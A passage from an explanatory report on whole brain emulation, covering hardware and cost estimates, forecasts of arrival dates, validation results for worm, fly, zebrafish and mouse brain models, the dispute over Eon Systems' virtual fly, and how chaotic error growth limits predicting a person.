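In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom gave a far wider range, from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations a second, depending on how much detail turned out to matter. The 2025 figure is near the bottom of that range, but nobody has ruled out the rest of it. Zanichelli and colleagues chose a plausible level of detail and calculated how much computing power it would need.

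Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate, also about 10<sup>15</sup>, is of the computing a machine would need to do the tasks a brain does, by any method, not the computing needed to copy its internal workings. The estimate was a useful guide when no AI system could do most of those tasks, but developers can now test their systems on them directly.

### Memory and communication between chips

Each synapse in the detailed version takes up about 16 bytes, which record its strength, its recent activity and where it leads. For 170 trillion synapses, that comes to 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the synapses alone would take 34,000 of them.

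A program that updated every synapse at every step would also have to read all of this 10,000 times a second. One H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second, so the program would need 9 million GPUs. Reusing data might reduce that to between 400,000 and a million.

Event-driven simulation avoids most memory reads but doesn't reduce storage, because a synapse has to stay in memory even when it is idle. Memory capacity then becomes the limit. With the extra data for learning, the synapses take up about 5 petabytes, or 3.5 at lower precision. Even the smaller figure would fill roughly 40,000 H100s, about eight times as many as the arithmetic requires.

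djbinder's central estimate is 20,000 GPUs. To get there, the memo assumes that modellers could delete many of the weakest synapses without changing how the brain behaves. Nobody has shown this in a detailed brain model, and it is a strange saving to make after spending billions of dollars on finding those synapses. A frozen emulation offers another way to reach a similar number. Without the data for learning, all 170 trillion synapses would take about 1.7 petabytes at lower precision and fit on about 21,000 GPUs.

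On paper, some computers are already big enough to run a human brain emulation. The supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and can do 1.74 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. It is much less clear whether it could move the data quickly enough. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years the peak speed of computing hardware has tripled, while memory speed has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, those rates make chips about 240 times faster but the links between them only about five times faster.

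The links matter because a spike in one part of the brain can affect neurons stored on thousands of other chips. All the chips have to finish one step and exchange their spikes before they start the next. At normal human speed, they have 100 microseconds for each step. At five times human speed they have 20, and calculating the neurons' voltages takes about 11 of those, leaving about 9 for everything else. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10, too few even for the voltages. At a hundred times, each step would have to take about one microsecond, which is roughly how long a message takes to travel to another chip and back. An emulation on this kind of hardware could therefore think a few times faster than a person, but not thousands of times faster.

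Chips designed for spiking networks could do better, because they handle spikes as events and keep memory close to the circuits that use it. The largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Holding a human brain's synapses would take more than 1,300 systems this size. The chips also may not suit detailed neuron models, because the voltages in those models change continuously.

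### The largest simulations so far

In 2024 a team led by Jianfeng Feng at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. Schons reports that the team used 14,012 GPUs and that simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, 120 times as long as in a living brain. The GPUs spent most of their time moving data.

This is far below the five times human speed that djbinder thinks possible. The Fudan model ran 600 times slower than that on a similar number of chips, although it used simple point neurons and had only about 600 synapses per neuron. Its GPUs were older and had much less memory, which explains some of the gap. But no large simulation has come close to the speed that the memo's prices are based on.

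It is also unclear how many synapses the model left out. In his guide, Schons gives a best guess of 2,000 per neuron for a real brain, about three times as many as the model had. But in *Building Brains on a Computer*, he says a real brain has five to ten times as many as the model, which would mean 3,000 to 6,000 per neuron. If the higher figures are right, a full emulation would need 1.5 to 3 times as much memory as the estimates above.

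The other landmark is a simulation of a mouse's cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) describes a model with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected brain regions. It has far fewer neurons than the Fudan model but represents each in much more detail, as a branching tree of compartments. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex at rest, so the run did not test whether the model could see, learn or control a body.

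The Fugaku run suggests that counting operations underestimates the computing power a simulation needs. According to GeekWire, the machine can perform more than 400 quadrillion operations a second. In 32 seconds, that would be about 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, nearly as many as Zanichelli and colleagues' detailed version needs for one second of an entire human brain, which has some 6,500 times as many synapses as the mouse model. The mouse model's more detailed neurons account for part of the difference, and the rest is probably hardware idling while it waits for data.

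Neither team copied the wiring of an actual brain. Feng's team estimated the connections from an MRI scan of his own brain, in which each point covers tens of thousands of neurons. The mouse team used databases of cell types and of the pathways between regions, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse. A scan like Feng's can show that two regions are strongly connected, but not which of their neurons connect to each other, and long-term memories probably depend on those individual connections.

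Both models therefore fall short of a minimal brain emulation, however many neurons they have. Feng's team compared the model's activity with scans of his brain and found a moderate correlation, but nobody could use the model to find out what Feng remembers or would decide. The runs are much better evidence about hardware, because the computer has to deliver roughly the same number of spikes whether or not the connections are correct.

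### What an hour of emulation would cost

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so 20,000 of them would cost $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. They would draw about 14 megawatts before cooling, whereas a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

djbinder compares this with a senior office worker who costs $200 an hour. At normal human speed the emulation would cost 200 times as much for the same work, and at five times human speed 40 times as much. Current AI systems are far cheaper than either. A 2,000-word memo takes a language model about 3,000 tokens, which cost between 3 and 9 cents at the prices djbinder uses. An emulation that needed three hours to write it would cost $120,000. This comparison is a little unfair, because many models also produce a lot of hidden reasoning before they answer. But even if that made the AI's memo a hundred times more expensive, the emulation's would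 still cost over 10,000 times as much.

djbinder describes these as rough estimates made with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The arithmetic is sound, but several of the inputs are guesses. The table shows what happens to the central estimate when one assumption changes. The last three rows extend djbinder's arithmetic to other cases.

| Assumption | GPUs | Cost per hour of emulated thought |
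|---|---|---|
| Central estimate, at normal human speed | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Keep all the weak synapses | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Update every synapse at every step | 400,000 to 1 million | $0.8 million to $2 million |
| Run at five times human speed | 20,000 | $8,000 |
| Give each neuron 500 compartments instead of 5 | About 230,000 | $460,000 |
| Run as slowly as the Fudan model | 20,000 | $4.8 million |
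| Compress the whole model to 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second | About 15 | $30 |

Speed and compression affect the cost most. If an emulation ran as slowly as the Fudan model, an hour of its thought would cost more than most people earn in a lifetime. If developers could compress it to Carlsmith's figure, it would cost less than the office worker.

One way to compress an emulation is distillation, or training a smaller neural network to imitate it. djbinder thinks this might work for a few seconds of behaviour but is much less confident about months or years, because the training data would have to include long, expensive runs of the full emulation. A distilled copy would also lose the original's internal workings unless its developers trained it to match activity inside the brain too. Without that training, it would be a simulation, and might fail on the unfamiliar questions that people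 would want an emulation to answer.

Predicting what a person would do is especially expensive because estimating probabilities takes many runs. A hundred runs of a ten-minute conversation would cost about $670,000 at the central estimate. For a choice the person would make half the time, the estimated probability would still have a standard error of five percentage points. Reducing this to one point would take 2,500 runs and cost nearly $17 million.

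Hardware would also limit the number of copies. djbinder cites a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One percent of that capacity would run 20 emulations.

### When a human emulation might arrive

The most explicit forecast is by Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. He assumed that emulation would arrive once a project could afford enough computing, scan a whole human brain and turn the scan into a running model. Because nobody knows when these will happen, he repeated the calculation 100,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he thought reasonable. For example, the computing budget varied between $1 million and $1 billion, and serious work on scanning began at some point in the following 30 years.

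In half of the successful runs of Sandberg's model, emulation arrived before 2064. The middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. These figures leave out the 20% of runs in which computers never became good enough. Counting those runs as failures moves the median to about 2070. Sandberg assumed that a scan contains the necessary information and that neuroscientists can eventually interpret it. He described the model as largely a combination of his own guesses.

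Robin Hanson, in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, objected that an early version of the model, which gave a median arrival date of 2059, had the cost of computing reach a permanent floor by about 2040. Sandberg later used different computing data and added a version without a floor. He reported that these alternatives did not drastically change his conclusions.

Computing was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of Sandberg's runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. But a supercomputer costing about $600 million, well within his budget, now has enough memory for a fairly detailed emulation, while researchers still lack both a human wiring map and the rules for turning one into a working model. Computing will probably not be the last requirement to arrive unless emulation needs much more detail.

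*The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (Eth, Foust and Whale, 2014) covers the period up to 2063. Eth, Foust and Whale thought the outcome depended mainly on whether researchers could develop tiny probes to collect data inside a living brain, and on whether the culture around emulation became cooperative or competitive, which gave them four scenarios. In the one they judged most likely, emulation arrives by 2063 and people use it for moderately cooperative ends, though the most likely of four scenarios may still have a probability well below half.

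Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, gave a reason to distrust such dates. Emulation depends on a large network of other technologies, and most forecasts consider only a few of them. A slow technology left out of a forecast could delay emulation. Alstott proposed mapping the network in detail to find such bottlenecks early. The missing update rules are a good candidate for one.

Schons's optimistic forecast is a mouse emulation in the mid-2030s and a human one in the late 2040s. This assumes generous funding, no major setbacks and early success with a fly or a fish. Part of his reasoning is that a human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's, and the cost per neuron would take 20 years to fall a thousandfold if it halved every two years. His more conservative forecast adds 20 to 50 years for the human emulation, putting it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

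Schons's $100 million budget for an insect emulation has question marks in place of the costs of further experiments on neuromodulators and on the growth and loss of connections. djbinder takes the late-2040s forecast to mean a frozen emulation of a generic brain, which could not learn. On that reading, an emulation that can learn and reproduces a particular person would take longer.

The most recent forecast is in a May 2026 Allen Institute article featuring Anton Arkhipov, one of the scientists behind the Fugaku run. According to the article, human emulation is "likely a few decades away" and would need an entire data centre and unprecedented funding, while emulations of a whole zebrafish or fly brain should arrive within three to eight years. Arkhipov co-authored the 2025 report on which Schons based his forecast, so their agreement adds little evidence. Sandberg's median also falls within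 Schons's range, but he and Schons both work on emulation and may share a tendency to be optimistic about it.

### Whether general AI comes first

djbinder expects general AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so even Schons's optimistic date for human emulation looks late. Recent progress supports this order. AI systems already prove theorems that mathematicians could not, while no model of a worm's 300 neurons is fully accurate. An emulation could still come first if governments stopped ordinary AI for decades, or if progress stalled just short of most intellectual work, but neither looks likely.

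General AI could then speed up emulation, though perhaps less than one might expect. It could take over proofreading and design better experiments, but neurons would not grow any faster. djbinder estimates how long the remaining physical work would take:

| Step | Time | Why it can't go much faster |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the update rules and check them | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of neurons grown in a dish takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
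| Scan and emulate a mouse, then compare behaviour | 2 to 4 months | A mistake means repeating the work with another mouse |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months | The chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

The steps mostly have to happen in order, because a failed human scan would destroy the brain for nothing. They add up to 7 to 20 months. djbinder puts the minimum at about six months, if everything works the first time and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment, but thinks more than a year is more realistic. Even that seems optimistic, since it allows only a few months to check whether a mouse emulation learns and ages normally. But if djbinder is right about general AI, and someone wants a human emulation enough to pay for it, one could arrive in the 2030s, well before Schons's date.

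Some people want a brain emulation for safety reasons. They hope that a copy of a trustworthy person would keep that person's values, whereas an AI system trained from scratch might have harmful goals. Many such copies could supervise other AI systems, or researchers could gradually make one copy more intelligent until it was safer than any rival. Schons began studying emulation largely for this reason, but he writes that he is now less certain because AI is developing so fast.

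djbinder raises several objections to this plan. The scan would kill the volunteer. Small changes in brain chemistry can alter a person's judgement and personality, so an emulation with slightly wrong update rules might behave as if drunk or insane. Making it more intelligent would be a much larger change than any drug. Researchers can also inspect and test ordinary AI systems more easily than they could a copied brain, and even a perfect copy of a good person might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances.

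These objections are strong against emulations built in a hurry, but weaker if governments halt ordinary AI for long enough to test emulations properly. djbinder accepts that this is the best case for the plan. The memo gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all, and a 10% chance that international politics would then allow such a halt, for a combined chance of 1%. Both numbers are guesses, but raising each to 30% would still give only 9%.

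*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises a different objection, close to Bostrom's worry that work on emulation might help somebody build neuromorphic AI first. It argues that researchers will learn to copy parts of the brain long before they can copy all of it. They might discover, for instance, how a group of neurons learns so much from so few examples, and AI developers could use that discovery immediately. The risk would grow throughout the project, which would bring no benefit until the end.

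The argument applies most clearly to update rules, which a learning machine would need, and is much weaker for wiring maps. One commenter agrees with most of the post but thinks mapping whole brains would do more good than harm.

Judging by history, the effect on AI would be small. djbinder lists the main advances in deep learning and finds that only the original idea of a neural network and one early design for processing images owed much to neuroscience. The memo estimates that $100 million spent on emulation before general AI arrives would bring general AI forward by about a day, and emulation itself by about nine days. But the past may be a poor guide, because neuroscientists have never known the brain's learning rules. If they discovered these rules, the effect could be much larger than a day, although AI systems that already do original mathematics would gain less from them than the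 systems of ten years ago would have.

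## Testing an emulation: results from worm, fly, fish and mouse

Nobody has a human emulation to test, but researchers have built models of several animals' brains and compared them with the living animals. They can make this comparison in four main ways.

The most common test is to record an animal's neurons, fit the model to part of the recording and see how well it predicts the rest. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off in both the animal and the model and compare the effects. To test behaviour, they connect the model to a simulated body in a closed loop, so that the model moves the body and each movement changes the sensory input the model receives next. To test learning, they would train the animal and the model identically and check that both change in the same way. A harder version would also test the scan, by teaching a living fly something, scanning its brain and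 seeing whether the model built from that scan can already do it.

Zanichelli and colleagues grade a model's behaviour partly on whether it remains accurate in situations unlike the ones used to fit it, because familiar conditions are much easier than new ones. Their scale for learning runs from seconds to days to years.

### Passing a test for the wrong reason

A model can predict held-out recordings well without having the right mechanism. This is hard to detect in a real brain because nobody knows the full mechanism. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) avoided this problem by using simZFish, a simulated zebrafish larva whose connections are all known. It has a body, eyes and a small brain circuit that makes it swim and turn to follow moving scenery.

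The team showed it moving stripes in four arrangements and recorded 36 units of its circuit. They set one arrangement aside for a final test. An AI system then wrote hundreds of programs to predict the activity, keeping and improving the better ones. The best program's errors on new recordings from the other three arrangements were just over a tenth as large as those of standard forecasting methods. Its accuracy fell sharply on the fourth arrangement.

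In the simulated fish, one layer of the circuit receives signals from the eyes and drives the next layer. The program made little use of this connection and predicted the second layer's activity from that layer's own recent past. This shortcut worked as long as the stripes moved in ways included in its training data.

The team then repeated the search with a description of the circuit's wiring, which listed the connections but not their strengths. The best program did far better on the unfamiliar stripes. It also identified which connections excite and which inhibit, and its error in estimating the influence of one unit on another was more than 30 times smaller. This is encouraging for emulations based on connectomes, which also lack most synaptic strengths. But the simulated circuit was tiny, the recordings were complete and the wiring description was correct, none of which would be true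 for a real brain.

A correct model can also fail a test if it lacks the animal's sensory input. When Lueckmann and colleagues ran the simulated fish's own equations without the signals from its eyes, the predictions were worse than guessing that every unit would stay at its recent average. The activity died away without visual input, whereas moving stripes had kept it going in the simulated fish. When the equations received the visual signals, the error fell to almost nothing.

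Behaviour in a body is probably the easiest test to pass for the wrong reason, because a controller with enough adjustable numbers and training can learn to walk whatever wiring it started from. *The digital sphinx* describes a network based on a worm's connectome that learned to steer a virtual fly by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and keeps those that earn a reward. One of the paper's published reviews calls the combination clearly absurd but accepts that the resulting movement is a satisfying imitation of a fly's.

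### The worm

One of the most complete worm models is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It connects a model of the worm's neurons, each divided into compartments, to a soft virtual body in a three-dimensional environment. The neurons drive the muscles, and the body's movements change its sensory input. The virtual worm approaches food in a zigzag, much as real worms do.

This is a real closed loop, which many better-known demonstrations lack. But it covers only one kind of movement, and a wrong model could produce the same zigzag. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published brain models of several animals from 0 to 3 on each of ten properties, and none scored highly on all ten.

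Four decades after the first worm connectome, researchers still can't derive the worm's neural activity from its wiring, as stimulation experiments by Randi and colleagues showed. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, cite this result as a warning about their own method. They also cite studies of worms and a small crustacean circuit that found that a wiring diagram limits the ways a circuit could work but does not determine which one it uses.

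The recordings are also short. For every animal Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed, the longest covered less than 1% of the animal's lifespan, which makes it hard to test whether a model changes with experience as the animal does. BAAIWorm's main result is about movement and doesn't show whether a model worm could learn, as real worms can.

### A fly brain with one fitted number

The fly model by Shiu and colleagues has undergone much more demanding tests. It contains 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, all with the same electrical properties, which the team took from earlier work on flies. Each rests at −52 millivolts (mV) and fires at −45 mV. Software had already predicted each neuron's transmitter from the microscope images, and the team used those predictions to decide whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. Neurons in the model fire only when stimulated.

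The team fitted only one number, the strength of a single synapse. They chose it using MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. With the strength set at 0.275 mV, making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second brought MN9 to roughly 80% of its maximum firing rate. The effect of a spike fades within a few milliseconds, before the receiving neuron can fully respond, so by the model's equations one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 mV. To make a resting neuron fire, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses at once, although repeated spikes add up.

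In the model, weak stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons activated 45 neurons and strong stimulation activated 455. To test whether the wiring mattered, the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths. Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons then activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with every time when the real strengths were used.

Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could activate MN9. Five of the ten are necessary for the fly's normal response to sugar, and the model identified three of those.

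Because the team had tuned the model to make sugar drive MN9, that response alone is not evidence that the model is right. For a better test, the team used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in the feeding region of living flies, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it predicted would not, 4 did.

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types had any effect in the living flies, so predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 87%. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm.

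The model also predicted that taste neurons labelled by the receptor Ir94e suppress feeding, although earlier work had linked them to an attraction to low levels of salt. When the team activated these neurons in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to a weak sugar solution but still responded to a strong one, as the model had predicted.

The model did nearly as well with water. The team silenced six types of neuron that the model predicted a fly needs in order to respond to water, and five of them were needed. They also silenced five types that responded to water in the model but that it predicted were not needed, and silencing four of these made no difference.

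### Grooming, and the share of predictions confirmed

A fly cleans its antennae when something disturbs them. In the model, Shiu and colleagues activated 147 touch- and vibration-sensing neurons from the antennae, and all four types of neuron already known to control this grooming responded.

Two groups of these sensing neurons connect directly to the same cell, aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would activate aBN1 strongly, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. From the synapse counts alone, one might expect both groups to activate it. In the model, three inhibitory neurons weaken the effect of the group with 78, but the team had not yet tested that explanation in a fly.

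Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% agreed with experiments. Without the predictions for 106 types of feeding neuron, most of which did nothing, 84% of the remaining 58 agreed. Some press coverage gives a higher figure. For example, Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* says the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, which may come from the test of the 106 types.

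The model failed to predict the roles of two neuron types, Phantom and Usnea. Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, apparently by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, but the model's neurons are silent at rest, so Phantom had nothing to inhibit. When the team blocked a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, which the model does not include, the flies behaved as if Usnea itself had been silenced.

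The results did not depend much on the fitted number. Making all synapses 30% weaker reduced the accuracy to 85%, and making them 30% stronger reduced it to 88%, with the sensory input adjusted to compensate. The assumption that the transmitter glutamate always inhibits mattered more. When the team reversed it, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false-alarm rate among the 106 types rose from 1% to 16%.

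This is the best evidence so far that a wiring map can predict what a brain's neurons do. But it covers quick reflexes, and the team considers the model's exact firing rates unlikely to be right. The experiments also used other flies, since the one whose brain was scanned was dead. They show that the model resembles flies in general, but they couldn't detect anything peculiar to the scanned fly, such as what it had learned.

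### Eon's virtual fly

Philip Shiu, the paper's first author, is now head of engineering at Eon Systems. In early March 2026, one of the company's founders posted a video of a virtual fly, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded an animal. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) cites "91% behavior accuracy". In the 2024 paper, 91% is the share of predictions about real flies' neurons and reflexes that held up. It does not measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

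Eon had connected the 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual fly body, inside a physics simulator called MuJoCo. But the brain model has no nerve cord to turn its commands into leg movements. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked how the brain could be controlling the legs without one, and whether the model showed known signs of working memory, such as the patch of activity that tracks which way a fly is facing.

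According to The Transmitter, the company used reinforcement learning to join the pieces and train the networks to walk like a fly. So at least some of the walking came from that training rather than the fly's wiring. Srinivas Turaga, who co-authored the fly vision model by Lappalainen and colleagues, told the magazine that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly.

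Eon could answer Turaga by shuffling the connections and showing that the virtual fly then stops behaving properly, as the 2024 paper did for sugar and MN9. But it had not published enough detail for anyone else to run this test. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had released code for the brain model, which was already public science, but not for the new part, the connection to the body.

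Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), came out two days after the announcement and was more modest, calling the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and a first step. Shiu told The Transmitter it was fair to say this was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and he would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Some of the strongest criticism came from people who want uploading to succeed. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, who had cautioned the company against claiming an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for the field to agree on what counts as success and how to measure it. A review of *The digital sphinx* was harsher, calling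 Eon's use of "brain uploading" deceptive.

The virtual fly is still a reasonable engineering project, since a brain model needs a body before anyone can test its behaviour. But "uploaded" implies that the software copies a particular fly, and Eon has published no test of whether it does. The company also plans to emulate a mouse within two years, but imaging a mouse's brain would alone take about four years with twenty of the fastest electron microscopes.

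### Flies playing video games

The male fly map includes the nerve cord, so a model built from it would avoid one objection to Eon's fly. By mid-September 2026, the map's release had prompted people to post videos of fly brains playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, running Doom, moving around in Minecraft and controlling a robot. Mineault concluded that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not show a full loop from sensing to movement.

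According to the Beat Saber video, the system had trained too heavily on a single song. It couldn't play others and made little use of what the virtual fly saw. It had more or less memorised a sequence of movements, so it would probably have played almost as well without seeing anything.

Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome's connection strengths until the system could do the task. Mineault says the wiring is irrelevant in these cases because the training produces the behavior. A simple test would be to replace the fly's wiring with random wiring and train again. If the simulated fly can still play Doom, the video of it playing is evidence about the training method and provides very little evidence about flies.

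Mineault enjoyed the videos and thought some real science might come of them, but wrote that getting a full loop to work in an intact connectome is still a research problem.

### Forecasting a fish's brain activity

*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public test of activity prediction. It uses a recording of 71,721 neurons in a single zebrafish larva, made over about two hours. The researchers held the fish in place and showed it nine kinds of scene, including drifting stripes, flashes of light and complete darkness. Some scenes moved in response to electrical signals from the fish's tail, as though it were swimming.

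The microscope took one image of the brain about every 0.9 seconds. A model receives either 4 images, covering less than four seconds, or 256, covering about four minutes, and forecasts the next 32, covering roughly half a minute. For eight of the nine scenes, the team trains models on the first 70% of the recording, uses the next 10% to choose between versions, and tests on the last 20%. The team uses the ninth scene, in which light and dark alternate on either side of the fish, only for testing. The score is the average gap between predicted and actual brightness, so lower is better.

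One simple baseline predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. Another predicts that each neuron will repeat its average response to the last few appearances of the same stimulus. Most of the models beat both, but by less than one might hope. With only four images as input, they beat the second baseline at the furthest point of the forecast in 53 of 120 runs.

*Aster* (2026) reports that the best human-designed model for predicting the next image from the previous four has an error score of 0.0182. Brightness is measured relative to each neuron's usual level, so the forecasts miss by about 1.8% of that level on average. This average is low partly because quiet neurons are easy to predict. Nobody knows the best possible score, because some of the brain's activity is random.

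AI systems now write competitive entries. *Aster* describes one that reached a score of 0.0182 after 34 attempts, using 1/190 as much computing as the human-designed model. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) reports another that beat all the original entries except when predicting one image ahead.

None of these programs is an emulation, because none contains the fish's wiring, but some can use information from many neurons at once. When given only four images, the model that forecasts from video of the whole brain did best overall, and its lead was largest at predicting one image ahead. But among the models that use a separate activity record for each neuron, those that could combine the records did not clearly outperform those that used only each neuron's own history. This is odd, since neurons constantly influence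 one another, but the recording may be too slow to show that influence. Some zebrafish neurons can fire about a hundred times between images, and the calcium signal blurs those spikes together.

The errors tended to be larger in the pallium than in other regions. The pallium probably helps with learning and memory, the abilities a useful human emulation would most need to copy.

The benchmark should become more useful for emulation once the wiring of this fish is ready, because modellers could then compare a wiring-based model with a purely statistical one on the same animal. By early 2025 Lueckmann and colleagues had found about 190,000 cell bodies in the electron microscope images, including non-neuronal cells, and matched about 45,000 cells to the recording. After the experiment with the simulated fish, several of the same researchers also proposed changing the task. Models would predict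 the activity of neurons further along from the activity of the sensory neurons, and would be judged mainly on unfamiliar stimuli.

Fish models have done better on single circuits. simZFish reproduces the mix of swims and turns that real larvae make when they see moving stripes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a model based on wiring accurately predicted activity in a circuit that controls the eyes.

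### The mouse visual cortex

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) built the most impressive predictor of mammalian brain activity covered here. They showed videos to mice and recorded neurons in several visual areas of the cortex, then trained an artificial neural network to predict the neurons' responses from the video and the mouse's eye position, running and pupil size.

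The team trained the main part of the network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze it and reused it for new mice, training only the smaller parts that adapt it to each animal. This greatly reduced the data they needed from a new mouse.

The model's score was the correlation between its predictions and the real responses, adjusted so that a perfect model would score 1 despite noise in the recordings. With less than 30 minutes of data from each new mouse, it scored above 0.65 on new natural videos. Models trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour of data to reach that score. Squaring the correlation gives roughly the share of the predictable variation that a model captures, so 0.65 corresponds to about 42%.

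The model also predicted responses to kinds of images it had never trained on, including flashing dots, moving dots, drifting striped patches and noise. It passed 0.55 on the striped patches after 16 minutes of natural video from the new mouse. The shortcut-using program failed this sort of test in the simulated fish.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, examined the network's internal stages as if they were parts of an animal's visual system. They showed it drifting patterns and compared its units with real neurons from the mouse retina and visual cortex. Its early stages were quite unlike the retina. They separated patterns poorly, and some of their units responded strongly to everything, which no retinal neuron does. A later stage, which keeps a memory of recent images, was much closer to the cortex. The final stages matched the mouse's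 neurons by combining many specialised features. Bertram and colleagues consider this method biologically implausible and call the model only a "partial digital twin".

By the definitions used here, the model is a very good simulation, not an emulation, because it has no connectome, covers only part of the cortex and does not represent the neurons between the eye and the cells whose activity it predicts. Success on unfamiliar stimuli is much better evidence that a model works as the brain does than success on familiar ones, but this case shows that it is not proof.

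For some purposes this doesn't matter. Wang and colleagues point out that they can keep running experiments on a good model of a mouse's visual responses after the mouse is dead. Researchers can usefully predict how those neurons would have responded to a new video without an emulation. But the model can't be used to predict what would happen if somebody silenced a particular cell in the retina, because nothing in it corresponds to that cell.

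### Results by animal

The table covers these models, as well as the earlier worm experiments by Randi and colleagues and the earlier fly vision model by Lappalainen and colleagues. "Not tried" means none of this work included the test.

| Animal | Unseen neural activity | Stimulating or silencing neurons | Behaviour in a body | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Weak for models based on wiring | Failed: the wiring-based model did worse than guessing the average | Passed for movement towards food (BAAIWorm) | Not tried |
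| Fly | Partly passed for vision: predictions agreed with 26 studies, but not every trained network matched the fly | Mostly passed for feeding and grooming: 91% of 164 predictions, including some about activity (Shiu and colleagues) | Unproven: Eon has not published how it joined brain and body | Not tried |
| Zebrafish larva | Partly passed: most forecasts beat simple guesses, but without using the wiring (ZAPBench) | Not tried on a living fish | Passed for following moving scenery (simZFish) | Not tried |
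| Mouse | Passed for vision, including new kinds of image, by a model that is not an emulation (Wang and colleagues) | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |

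## Predicting what a particular person will do

Researchers could ask an emulation to predict the next word its original would say, a choice the person would make tomorrow, or a habit the person would keep for years. The emulation is more likely to be right about a twenty-year habit than about the next word, even though the next word comes sooner, because the habit has presumably left lasting changes in the brain's structure. The next word depends on what the brain was doing at that moment, and scanning loses any information held only in ongoing activity. Sandberg and Bostrom think the likely result is amnesia for the time just before the scan, so the emulation couldn't finish a sentence its original had started.

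### How small errors grow

Weather forecasts are much better for the next few days than for the next few weeks. The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather* explains that this is because small errors in measuring today's conditions grow into big errors later in the forecast. If a brain is chaotic like the weather, an emulation that starts with slightly wrong voltages will also drift away from the original.

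While the error is small, it grows exponentially:

δ(t) = δ₀e<sup>λt</sup>

Here δ₀ is the error at the start, δ(t) is the error after time t, and λ (lambda) is the growth rate. Suppose the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ. Setting δ(t) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the time until the forecast fails:

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

For example, if λ is 2 per second, the error doubles about every 0.35 seconds. If the emulation starts with an error of one millionth of the normal range of brain activity, and the forecast fails when the error reaches a tenth of that range, the error has to grow 100,000-fold. This takes ln(100,000)/2, or about 5.8 seconds. Measuring the brain a thousand times more accurately would add only 3.5 seconds.

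The formula covers errors in the starting state. A wrong synaptic strength is worse, because it adds a new error at every step.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how fast small differences grow in normal human brain activity. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a review of the evidence, gives a doubling time of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds during epileptic seizures and 5 to 10 milliseconds for some connected neurons in guinea pigs. Researchers disagree about whether normal brain waves recorded from the scalp show chaos or just noise. Noise would also limit prediction, because a modeller can add random numbers with the right statistics, but they won't match the random events in the original brain.

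The error also can't keep growing exponentially. It levels off once it is as large as the normal range of activity, and by then the emulation is doing something the person might have done, but not what they actually did.

### One extra spike in a rat's cortex

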